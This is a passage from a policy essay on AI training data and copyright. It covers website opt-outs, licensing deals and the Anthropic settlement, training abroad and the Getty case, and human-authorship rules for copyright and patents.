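Developers lose little when owners opt out, partly because other sites republish the same material. In the full collection, 0.35 percent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. Removing the websites of the newspaper and other objectors lowered that share only to 0.27 percent. An opt-out therefore also protects the owner less than it seems to.

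The restricted model was worse at using facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims written to fool it. It also had a gap in medicine, where several large publishers block crawlers. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the objecting sites and trained it on 100 billion more. Including the medical sites in the additional training raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. The same addition made no clear difference to a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, so losing specialist sources may do more harm as models improve.

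The main experiment also used only a small part of the collection, so neither model ran short of text. An 8 percent cut would matter more to a developer that wants to train on everything available. Blocking has also become easier. The UK government cites an estimate that 79 percent of top news sites have some protection against AI scraping, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now blocks AI crawlers by default unless the crawlers' operators pay.

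Swiss universities have since tried the same restriction on a much larger scale. In September 2025 they released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, none from sites that had opted out. Before it was trained to follow instructions, it scored about as well on general tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was a year older. That suggests developers can respect opt-outs and still build a good large model, though not necessarily one of the best.

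### Copyrighted books and newspapers

Norwegian publishers complained to their government in 2023 about the use of their works in AI training, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out what those works were worth. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each. Some were trained only on freely available text, and others also on protected books and newspapers, with the owners' consent. The table shows how adding each kind of material changed the average score across 28 tasks.

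| Protected material added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers | +6.7% |
| Non-fiction and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The full collection also contained more foreign text than the free one, to keep the balance of languages the same. The models trained on only some of the protected material got about 16 percent more training than the model they started from. The poor result for fiction may partly reflect the choice of tasks, which did not include storytelling. The model trained with fiction did write more varied text.

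Newspapers mattered much more for Norwegian than they did in the Swiss experiment on web pages. Norwegian has far fewer speakers than English, so fewer other pages probably repeat what the newspapers said. Restrictions may therefore slow AI more in small languages.

Norwegian developers can also get around the problem by starting from a foreign model. De la Rosa and colleagues found that training on protected works made very little difference when they started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more hardly helped. Mistral has not published its training data, so the model may also have been trained on similar protected works. In that case, the Norwegian developer would avoid needing a licence by relying on someone else's copying.

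The results also led some newspaper owners to demand a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the team use their text, and the team could not release its original models. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed about as well.

### Buying and scanning printed books

Anthropic got books without a licence or a pirate library by buying and scanning printed copies. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". According to Judge Alsup's ruling in the *Bartz* case, Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

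Alsup allowed this because Anthropic had paid for each copy, replaced it with a single digital one and did not pass the files to anyone else. If other American judges agree, the price of a used book will limit what authors can charge for training. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, the HarperCollins deal paid authors 125 times as much, at $2,500 a book. A developer would pay that only for something extra, such as clean files, new titles or protection from lawsuits. Authors earned nothing from the copies Anthropic bought second-hand.

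Buying and scanning printed books is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, so losing pirated copies would delay it by months at most. A start-up would find it harder, since a million books at $20 each cost $20 million before any training begins. Scanning also can't replace material that nobody sells in print, such as subscription databases and paywalled website archives.

Buying books and scanning them to train models depends on American law. In the UK, a company that buys a book still needs permission to scan it for a commercial model, and in the EU the publisher can opt out.

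### Text written by other models

Developers also train models on text that other models have written, known as synthetic data. About 40 percent of the training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic. Phi-4 did better on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics than GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as its teacher. Synthetic data reduced Microsoft's need for human writing but did not remove it, because Microsoft based much of the synthetic text on passages from web pages, books and code, and the rest of the mixture included ordinary web pages.

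Developers need the fewest human examples in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned by attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct solutions. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent, with no worked solutions from people at this stage. However, DeepSeek started with a model already trained on a huge collection of human text. The method is also harder to apply to novels or legal opinions, because no program can reliably mark them right or wrong.

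If each generation of models learns only from the previous one's output, rare facts and unusual styles gradually disappear. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents most of this loss. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the human text they already have, and this stored text gives established firms an advantage if the law later makes such text harder to collect.

Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of their collection because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed works can produce text that is free for anyone to use. Copyright protects against copying, so synthetic text that repeats nothing from a protected work probably doesn't infringe, even if training the model that wrote it did. If courts take that view, a licensing rule would mainly affect firms that train models directly on protected works, and other firms could train on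 those models' output.

Developers that train on the output of another firm's model would need that firm's permission instead of the publishers'. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Such terms are hard to enforce, but they give the largest AI developers some of the power that archive owners have over human works.

### Training in another country

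A developer can also keep its training data unchanged and train in another country. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government expects flexible copyright law to attract training to places such as the United States, the EU and Japan, although other factors matter too. Moving is fairly easy because engineers can run the computers remotely. The government knows of no frontier training in UK data centres, but British staff still design and develop frontier models, work that contributed about £2 billion to the UK economy in 2024.

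Getty Images sued Stability AI to try to stop it from offering Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained abroad, in Britain. Getty had also claimed that Stability trained the model on Getty's pictures in the UK, but dropped that claim during the trial after admitting that it had no evidence the training took place there (Tobitt, 2025). In December 2025 the judge had the formal order state that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could later say the court had decided it (transcript in The National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). English courts have therefore still not ruled on whether training a generative model in the UK infringes copyright.

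Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK by offering the model there. HLC's *United Kingdom*, a legal guide, explains that the judge accepted part of the argument, because an import can be a download rather than a physical object. But she dismissed the claim because the model had never stored Getty's pictures.

The judge let Getty appeal, saying that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the case was due before the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. Getty argues that a product can be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it contains no copies. If the judges agree, they will also have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright,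 as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out. If Getty wins on both questions, many foreign models would be risky to offer in Britain. Getty has reportedly spent around £7 million on the case so far, more than most photographers could afford.

### Rules tied to market access

Parliament could close this route without waiting for the courts. The strictest of the four options that the UK government assessed would require licences even for models trained abroad and sold in the UK, so developers could no longer avoid the requirement by training elsewhere. A House of Lords committee called for a "licensing-first" approach in March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026), but the government has proposed no such law.

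If the UK required licences for training data, developers might leave the market instead of paying. A licence is mostly a fixed cost, because the developer trains the model once and sells it everywhere. Suppose the licences cost £3 billion and the developer expects to earn £1 billion in the UK. It would withdraw the model, and British authors would receive nothing for it. If countries where it expects to earn £10 billion in total adopted the same rule, it would pay once and sell in all of them. Developers might also delay a release, raise prices or build a weaker model for Britain alone. The government says there is little evidence on how licensing costs compare with UK revenues, so it is unclear which is likely.

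If foreign developers withdrew their models from the UK, businesses outside the AI industry would also be hurt. Among UK firms that use AI, about 44 percent use ready-made software from outside suppliers and 22 percent use AI they developed in-house. Many small companies also adapt large foreign models for particular jobs, and they would lose the models their products depend on. Enforcement would be difficult because a regulator would need to know which works a foreign company had used, and the government thinks a complete list may be impossible to produce.

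The EU's AI Act takes a milder approach. It requires developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, and its preamble applies this wherever the training takes place. The UK government has seen no developer withdraw a model because of the Act's transparency rules. If the Swiss experiments are a good guide, developers can leave out the sites that object with little loss in a model's general ability. A rule that required a licence for every protected work would leave them with a dataset closer to the Common Pile.

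## Who is paid when AI training must be licensed

If a developer needs a licence for every protected work, it has to pay whoever holds the rights, who is often not the person who created the work. Newspapers own what their staff reporters write, studios usually own their screenwriters' scripts, and novelists grant publishers exclusive rights in return for royalties. Critics therefore argue that licensing mostly pays firms that control large stocks of works or data and does little for the people whose work AI may replace. Enough licensing deals are now public to test much of this argument.

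### Dividing the Anthropic settlement

The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best-documented case, because a judge had to approve every deduction. The table's figures come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lawyers for the authors and publishers | $101.6 million |
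| Expenses and the cost of running the settlement | $20.9 million |
| The three who brought the case | $15,000 each |
| Owners of the 440,490 works claimed | $1,377.5 million, or about $3,127 a work |

The lawyers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, which the judge called a windfall. They received nearly 6.8 percent of the settlement fund, below the usual benchmark of 25 percent. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts their pay at about $2,950 for each hour of work the court credited. Almost 92 percent of the fund went to copyright owners.

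Publishers received much more than the lawyers. The Authors Guild's guide for claimants, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, explains that the author and publisher of an ordinary trade book split the award equally unless their contract says otherwise, so each gets about $1,560. Self-published authors and authors who have recovered their rights keep the whole award. Textbooks have no standard split. If publishers took half of every award, they would collect about $690 million. The real figure is probably lower because many authors own their rights, though some textbook contracts may give the publisher more than half.

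The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for each book, so the largest payments go to the firms with the most books. Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about bad deals, estimates in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that the publisher Bloomsbury will get about $21 million for 14,087 titles. Bloomsbury's authors should receive a similar sum between them, but most will get only one or two payments of about $1,500 each.

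Many authors got nothing from the settlement because it covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded them or within three months of publication. That left 482,460 works, equal to about 7 percent of the seven million pirated copies, some of which were duplicates. Some authors missed out because their publisher had failed to register the book. The publisher Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what such mistakes cost them.

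The first instalment of Anthropic's copyright settlement, $2,203.56 per work, was due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. An author gets the same sum whether AI has taken all of their income or none of it, because the settlement compensates owners for piracy. Owners gave up only claims about past copying for training, and can still sue over what Claude writes or what Anthropic does next. Veltman (2026) reports in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors consider the payment small compared with the continuing threat from AI.

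### What archive owners earn from deals, and what they pass on

Less is known about who is paid under licensing deals than under the settlement, because most of the contracts are private. *The AI licensing economy* (February 2025), by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveys the known agreements. CREATe's submission to the British government that month, *Copyright and AI* (2025), concludes that licensing is spreading whatever the UK decides, because developers want good data and the law is uncertain in several large countries. It also finds that income from these deals "does not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers".

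The table gives what companies have disclosed or newspapers have reported about some of the larger deals.

| Seller | What the seller receives | What the people who made the work receive |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, from OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | No announced share for reporters |
| *The New York Times*, from Amazon | $20–25 million a year | No announced share for reporters |
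| Reddit, from Google and others | $203 million over two to three years | Nothing |
| Taylor & Francis, from several AI firms | Over $75 million in 2024 | Royalties on books if the contract provides them |
| HarperCollins, from Microsoft | $2,500 a book | $2,500 a book, if the author agrees |
| Shutterstock, from several AI firms | $104 million in 2023 | A share paid through a contributors' fund |

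These sums are modest for the sellers too. News Corp's deal is worth about half a percent of its yearly revenue, and Amazon's payments come to about 1 percent of what the *Times* earns. The sellers may still value them highly, because licensing existing articles costs little and most of the income is profit. *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, from the newsletter Media and the Machine, reports that most of the 44 publisher deals it tracked combine a fixed payment with one that depends on use.

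How much licensing income reaches the people who did the work depends mainly on the contracts they signed before AI companies came along. Staff reporters don't own the copyright in their articles, so any share depends on their employer or union. The French newspaper *Le Monde*, for example, has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from AI licensing. Academics usually sign over the copyright in journal articles without payment. HKUST Library's *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to AI* warns researchers that publishers such as Taylor & Francis and Wiley have licensed scholarly work for AI training.

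HarperCollins treated its authors better than most sellers did. It asked each author for permission, limited the licence to three years and split the fee of $5,000 a book equally with the author. The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, welcomed the request for permission but thought half the fee was far too much for a publisher that was only passing on an offer.

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, but Reddit's terms let the company license the posts to others. The $203 million in licensing contracts that Reddit disclosed would come to about $2.80 for each of the roughly 73 million people who used the site daily at the time. Reddit would gain a lot from such contracts even if every user had an equal share of the rights, because no single post is worth much to a developer.

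Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, makes the same point about images. Stable Diffusion learned from more than two billion images, and Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when the model became famous. If Stability had paid its entire value to the images' owners, they would have received a one-time payment of about 50 cents per image.

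Slater's example understates what a lasting licence could bring, because AI firms have become far more valuable since 2022 and could pay every year. But individuals would still receive little. If developers earned $10 billion a year from image generators and paid a tenth of it in royalties, the owners of two billion images would again get 50 cents per image, this time every year. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures would earn $500 a year, and an agency with 100 million would earn $50 million before paying its photographers.

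### Small sellers and the number of deals

The number of deals has grown quickly. Ed Newton-Rex, who certifies AI models trained with permission, told a House of Lords committee that AI companies and rights holders had made at least 30 "massive deals" before 2025, and that he knew of many others the press had not reported. In the same session, Reema Selhi said that the market was not yet giving value back to creative rights holders, and that many of them gain nothing from agreements that sell access to works without licensing the copyright.

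Research for the BPI, the British record labels' trade body, counted 274 AI licensing contracts across the creative industries by 2026, according to Music Week's *BPI report*. The count doesn't show how much money changed hands. Music accounts for 26 of the most important contracts. Interspace Music's *BPI Report Outlines AI Licensing Recommendations* says the negotiators were mostly the three major record companies, the collecting societies and Merlin, which bargains for independent labels.

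In a survey of BPI members, 77 percent of independent firms thought AI licensing was important to future growth, but only 16 percent were exploring partnerships (BPI's *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026)). A quarter of medium-sized independent firms had completed a deal, compared with 5 percent of small ones (Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*). Only 31 independent firms answered, so the 16 percent represents five companies and the 5 percent probably one.

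News looks similar. Newstex's *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes* summarizes a Center for Journalism & Liberty report that describes a few large deals, a growing layer of middlemen and a majority of publishers who receive nothing. Newstex sells licensing services to the publishers left out of these deals. Licensing may be spreading faster in book and journal publishing. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* says the number of British publishers that license to AI firms will almost double within a year.

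### What the record labels changed at Udio and Suno

Udio and Suno are start-ups whose software turns a short written request into a finished song. In 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both for training on recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with both start-ups the following month. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's deal with Suno.

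Under Universal's settlement with Udio, users can no longer download songs and do what they like with them, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The songs now stay inside a "walled garden". After users protested, Udio gave them 48 hours to save the songs they had already made. The two companies planned a subscription service for 2026 on which fans could remix songs by artists who had given permission.

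Suno agreed to smaller changes. It said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026, stop free users from downloading songs and limit how many songs paying users could download each month.

Someone who needed background music for an advertisement could have used Udio instead of hiring a composer, but under the settlement its songs can't leave the service, so they can't be used that way. The copyright claim clearly changed the direction of automation here, by shifting one product from replacing musicians towards entertaining their fans, though the effect on musicians' work as a whole is probably small. ElevenLabs, another AI company, made licensing deals with Merlin and the music publisher Kobalt and sells a generator whose songs customers can download and use commercially.

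Universal Music Group (2025) says the licences will bring its artists and songwriters new revenue, on top of the settlement money. According to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*, artists who opt in will be paid both for training and for songs that users make from their work. But *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal* reports that the financial terms are secret, so nobody outside the companies knows what artists will earn, and artists can't check whether their share is fair.

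A right to opt in is worth most to stars, since a remixing service without famous voices would attract few subscribers. Session musicians, who play on other people's recordings for a flat fee, usually have no claim on licence income and cannot veto a licence. James Petrillo's union fund of the 1940s paid musicians whom records had displaced, but as far as the companies have disclosed, these settlements pay only people who own or appear on the recordings.

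### Whether only rich developers can pay

Licensing could also concentrate the AI industry in fewer companies. A fixed fee, like the $2 million fee in the earlier example, hurts small firms most. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only a few large companies can afford good data, and that better data will increase their lead. It recommends a statutory or collective licence that gives every qualified developer the same terms.

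The law professor Matthew Sag notes in *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have together spent hundreds of millions of dollars on deals with publishers since mid-2023. He thinks such deals can't solve the training-data problem, because a model needs far more text than any set of publishers can sell. If he is right, a strict licensing rule would leave even rich developers short of data, though less so than other developers.

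Copyright Alliance's *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West* says the opposite, that smaller firms such as ProRata and Bria signed most of the early licences while the largest companies tended to take what they wanted. The BPI's list of music deals also includes many start-up buyers. These examples show that a small company can buy a licence if the seller accepts a share of revenue instead of a large upfront payment.

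However, these small firms mostly make narrower products than the large developers. Bria sells an image generator trained on pictures from agencies. ProRata runs a search service that answers questions from licensed publications and shares half its revenue with the publishers, but it relies on language models that other companies trained. A firm can therefore pay for the articles its product quotes and leave the much larger question of what the underlying model was trained on to that model's developer.

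The computers needed to train a leading model already cost more than most start-ups can raise, so a licensing rule would mainly strengthen an existing barrier to building one. The rule would do more harm to firms that want to train a mid-sized model for one industry. For them, the price of a licence may matter less than whether the owner will sell one at all. Thomson Reuters, for example, refused to license its material to Ross.

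Owners have little reason to license their work to only one developer unless that developer pays them to exclude the others, as Aeolian did with music publishers. So far they have mostly sold to several. The Associated Press has licensed both OpenAI and Google. Udio made deals with Universal and Warner within weeks of each other. Non-exclusive deals let a second developer buy the same material if it can afford the price.

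### Platforms that already hold their users' work

Some companies would need fewer licences than others. People who upload videos to YouTube or photographs to Instagram accept terms that let the platform use the uploads in many ways, and Google and Meta have both trained AI on material from their own services. If courts required permission for all training, Google and Meta could rely on terms their users had already accepted, while a competitor would have to find the uploaders one by one. Slater counts Google and Meta among the likely winners from a licensing rule, along with media companies such as Disney, Getty and Universal.

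This advantage is probably limited, for two reasons. Users can license only what they own, so a fan who uploads a film clip gives the platform no rights in the film. The platforms' own behaviour also suggests that social media posts are a poor substitute for professional writing. Meta had billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram when it downloaded pirated books to train Llama, and Google, which owns YouTube, pays Reddit and the Associated Press for text.

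Reddit's position doesn't depend much on copyright. When it sued Anthropic in 2025 for scraping the site, it relied mainly on its user agreement, because it does not own its users' posts. A court ruling that all training is fair use would weaken publishers in negotiations, but Reddit could still charge for convenient access to its data and try to block anyone who didn't pay. Stronger copyright would in theory give users a claim, but they would probably sign it away by accepting Reddit's terms, as they have already done with rights to their posts.

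### The argument that copyright is the wrong tool

Slater, who worked on Google's public policy team until 2022, argues that licensing is largely irrelevant to whether companies replace people. Copyright owners generally assume that developers can build good models from licensed material. If they are right, a company that wants to replace an illustrator with AI will use a licensed model, and the illustrator will still lose the job. A record label could even train a model on its own catalogue and stop paying for studios.

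This is mostly right but too strong. Licences can raise a model's price or leave gaps in what it learned, and under the adoption rule some buyers should then keep their workers longer. Owners can also put conditions on a licence, as Universal did with Udio. But they choose those conditions to protect their own business, so musicians benefit only when their interests match the label's. Paying creators can even speed up their replacement, as in the model by Luo and colleagues.

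In *Chokepoint Capitalism*, law professor Rebecca Giblin and novelist and activist Cory Doctorow compare giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, since the bullies will take that too. Doctorow expects labels and publishers to write a new right over AI training into their standard contracts, so that a musician has to give it up to get a record deal. Giblin and Doctorow would rather see collective bargaining, time limits on copyright contracts and rules that let artists check their royalty statements.

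*ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, takes up the lunch money comparison and adds other objections. An artist who wins one lawsuit may have to sue again when other companies train new models on the same work. The cost of lawsuits may also protect large AI companies, because they can promise to cover their customers' legal bills and newcomers can't.

The essay's most interesting objection is that copyright payments go to an illustrator whose picture a model learned from, but not to the person who labeled the picture. Models also depend on low-paid people, many of them in poorer countries, who label data and filter out violent or abusive material. The essay considers it unfair to rank one kind of work above the other when AI companies need both equally. A tax or a public fund could pay both groups.

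Licensing also leaves out some people who lose work to AI. An illustrator whose pictures were never in a training set can lose work just as easily as one whose pictures were, but only the second is paid for a licence. The biggest payments will probably go to people with large, well-known bodies of work. People at the start of their careers may have the most to lose, but they have little to license.

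### Collective licences, consent and the supply of new work

Defenders of licensing answer that these faults come from how the money is shared, and that better rules could fix them. In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells licences to copy published text, has worked with bodies that represent publishers and authors to develop a collective licence for AI training. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* calls it the first voluntary licence of its kind in the world. A scheme like this can pay authors whom no AI company would approach directly, and the authors' society pays its members without going through their publishers.

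Collective licensing depends on developers agreeing to buy licences. According to a LexisNexis summary of a survey of EU governments, collecting societies in the EU rarely license AI training, mainly because developers won't negotiate. Collective licensing is therefore a way to divide the money once the law requires payment, but it doesn't settle whether the law should require it.

CREATe suggests giving authors and performers a legal right to a share of whatever their publisher or producer earns from AI developers. British performers already have a similar right when a radio station plays their records, and they cannot sign it over to the record company. Such a right is probably the best reply to Giblin and Doctorow, because companies could not use contracts to take the creators' share. They could still pay smaller advances, and the right would do nothing for people who contributed no protected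 work.

Others want to strengthen consent. HarperCollins showed that a publisher can ask its authors one at a time, and the law firm CMS expects some licences to let owners choose particular uses or withdraw later. But *ARTificial* warns that freelancers may feel unable to refuse if their competitors agree. It gives the example of translators and other video game workers, whose contracts already stop them from listing their own work in a portfolio. A union can refuse on behalf of all its members, as the Writers Guild threatened to in 2023, but Slater notes that most artists don't belong to one.

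Economists defend payment mainly as a way to encourage new work. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang model a market in which people decide whether to create and AI companies decide how much to invest. When training data is plentiful, training without payment benefits everyone, including creators, who can use the better AI. When data is scarce, it can hurt both creators and consumers, because people make less of the new work that future models need. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online image market that began to accept AI-made work. Buyers had more to choose from, but people who worked without AI left the market.

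If the aim is to keep people creating, the money should go to new work, but much of it has gone to old work. The Anthropic settlement pays for books finished years earlier, and a payment to Bloomsbury for its backlist gives nobody a reason to write. News deals serve that aim better when they cover a continuing supply of articles, because the publisher must keep employing reporters to provide them.

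### Treating intellectual property as labour law

Tang disagrees with both sides. Tang argues that copyright and patent laws, like labour law, determine how creative workers and large firms divide the value of the work, and that lawmakers should judge them partly on that. Lawyers usually judge these laws by how many works and inventions they encourage, and consider the creator only as a means to that end.

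Tang gives four reasons for the comparison. Most creative work now happens inside organisations, where the law helps firms to direct it. Some rules openly divide rights between worker and firm, such as the work-for-hire rule and the termination right, which lets an author who sold a copyright take it back, generally after 35 years. Firms have also used intellectual property to keep employees from moving to competitors in places where the law won't enforce non-compete agreements. And in unionised industries such as film, copyright creates many of the jobs, because a studio hires writers to make something it can own.

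The framework doesn't always favour stronger rights. Giving a studio more copyright may do nothing for its writers, whose interests often conflict with the studio's, as their different reactions to AI showed. Slater and Tang agree that one remedy is competition between the firms that buy creative work. In 2022 an American judge blocked Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably have lowered authors' advances for expected bestsellers. The ruling didn't require proof that readers would pay more for books.

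Tang's view explains the uneven results of the AI deals better than the size of the payments does. Novelists received half of an award because they had kept some ownership of their books, but newspaper reporters and Westlaw's editors had no ownership to bargain with. Stronger copyright in training data would preserve that difference, while a rule giving employees or freelancers a fixed share would reduce it.

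Tang's examples also suggest that such a rule is hard to write well. Congress intended the termination right to help authors who had sold their work too cheaply, but it doesn't cover works made for hire, and few works still earn money after 35 years. An author who signed a contract in 2026 could first use the right in about 2061, long after today's models have gone out of use. An illustrator who loses commissions this year needs money or other work much sooner.

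## Denying copyright and patents to work done without a human author or inventor

In the United States and most other countries, no one can copyright a picture or patent an invention that a machine produced without a human author or inventor, so anyone may copy it. A firm that replaces its illustrators with AI therefore gives up the right to stop others from copying its pictures, while a firm whose illustrators use AI as a tool usually keeps that right for at least part of the work.

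This lowers the return on full automation, but only where ownership is worth something. Let V be what a work earns if the firm owns it, U what it earns if anyone can copy it, and H the cost of the smallest human contribution that secures the right. If AI does the rest either way, the firm pays for a person when

V − U > H

Suppose a film character would earn a studio $10 million more with copyright than without it, and hiring an artist to contribute enough to qualify costs $50,000. The studio would hire the artist. A web banner that runs for a week might earn only $20 more with copyright, because hardly anyone wants to copy it, so its owner wouldn't pay an artist $300. The film studio still has no reason to buy more human work than the law requires. If ten artists used to design its characters, it may now need one. The effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on how much human work the law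 requires, which courts and officials are still defining.

### Copyright and the Creativity Machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register the copyright with the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

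In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit relied on the wording of the Copyright Act to deny copyright to a work without a human author. Under the Act, the length of a copyright depends on the author's lifespan, the author's heirs can inherit rights, and an owner must sign to transfer them. A machine has no lifespan, heirs or signature. The judges did not base the decision on protecting artists' jobs.

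Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* points out that the court also left open a large question: whether Thaler could have claimed to be the author himself because he made and used the machine. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), groups on both sides of the debate wanted the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government's lawyers advised the justices not to take the case, and the justices refused it on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that they could still take up the question in a later case.

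### How much a person has to do

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements. An artist can meet this test if her own drawing is still visible in the output, or if she arranges or alters the output creatively.

The US Copyright Office considers prompts alone insufficient to make someone the author of an AI-generated picture. To illustrate this, it described a cat in a prompt and examined the resulting picture. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) lists details the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office also considers repeated prompting insufficient. In 2023 it refused to register the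 AI-made parts of a prize-winning picture by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts.

Photographers faced a similar objection in the nineteenth century. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because of the human touches the photographer had given it. But a photographer can change a pose and nothing else, while rewriting a prompt produces a new picture that may differ in ways nobody asked for.

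Newer tools give users more of the control that a photographer has. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered a picture that the head of Invoke, a software company, had made by having AI redo chosen parts of an image about 35 times. The registration covers how he selected and arranged the parts but not the parts themselves, so others may be free to reuse them. Still, 35 edits might take an afternoon, which suggests that H is low for a single picture.

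The Office also considered whether Congress should create a new right for purely AI-made work, and concluded that nobody had made the case for one, partly because existing incentives were sufficient. It also worried that a large volume of AI output could crowd out human work, in which case extra legal protection would undermine the purpose of copyright. This comes closer than the court's opinion to a deliberate choice in favour of human creators, though the Office was advising against a change in the law, not proposing to slow AI down.

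### Inventions without an inventor

Thaler also tried to patent a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2022 the Federal Circuit ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor under US law, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too. Courts in the UK and Australia also ruled against him. South Africa granted the patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent before granting one.

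These cases did not settle how much a person must contribute when AI does part of the inventing. In February 2024 the US Patent Office (USPTO) told its examiners to ask whether at least one person had contributed significantly, using a test that courts had developed for disputes between human co-inventors. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach in November. The Office reasoned that because AI is not a person, someone working alone with it has no co-inventor, so a test for co-inventors does not apply. It now compares AI to laboratory equipment, software or a research database.

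A lone inventor must have conceived the invention. The guidance takes its definition of conception from older court decisions, which require a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

Read literally, this looks harder to satisfy than the 2024 test, because a person can contribute significantly to an invention without having the complete idea. In practice it may be easier, because the Office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so examiners will rarely investigate. Patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed and that the new leadership simply wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

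The guidance also covers applications first filed abroad, whose earlier filing date can decide which of two rivals gets a patent. An applicant can't use that date if the foreign application names only an AI system as inventor, so applicants like Thaler, who insist on crediting the machine alone, lose it. If the foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the applicant can keep the date by listing only the person in the United States.

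### Countries that protect machine-made work

British copyright law has protected works with no human author since 1988. It treats the person who made the arrangements needed to create the work as its author and gives the work 50 years of protection. India, Ireland and New Zealand have similar provisions. In 2026 the UK government proposed to drop the protection, while keeping copyright for people who use AI as a tool.

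British judges have rarely had to apply the rule. The best-known case, from 2006, concerned the on-screen images in a pool video game. If ownership of machine-made work attracted a lot of investment, the UK might have gained from offering it for nearly four decades, but for most of that time computers produced little worth owning.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register it. Ukraine introduced a special 25-year right for computer-generated material the same year. A company that sells worldwide can't rely on any of these laws alone, and may add human work to qualify for copyright in the United States.

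### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood studios depend on owning what they make, so their contracts show how much they care about the human-authorship rule. The article on generative AI in the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement says that AI-generated text is not "literary material", the contract's term for a writer's work (WGA, 2023).

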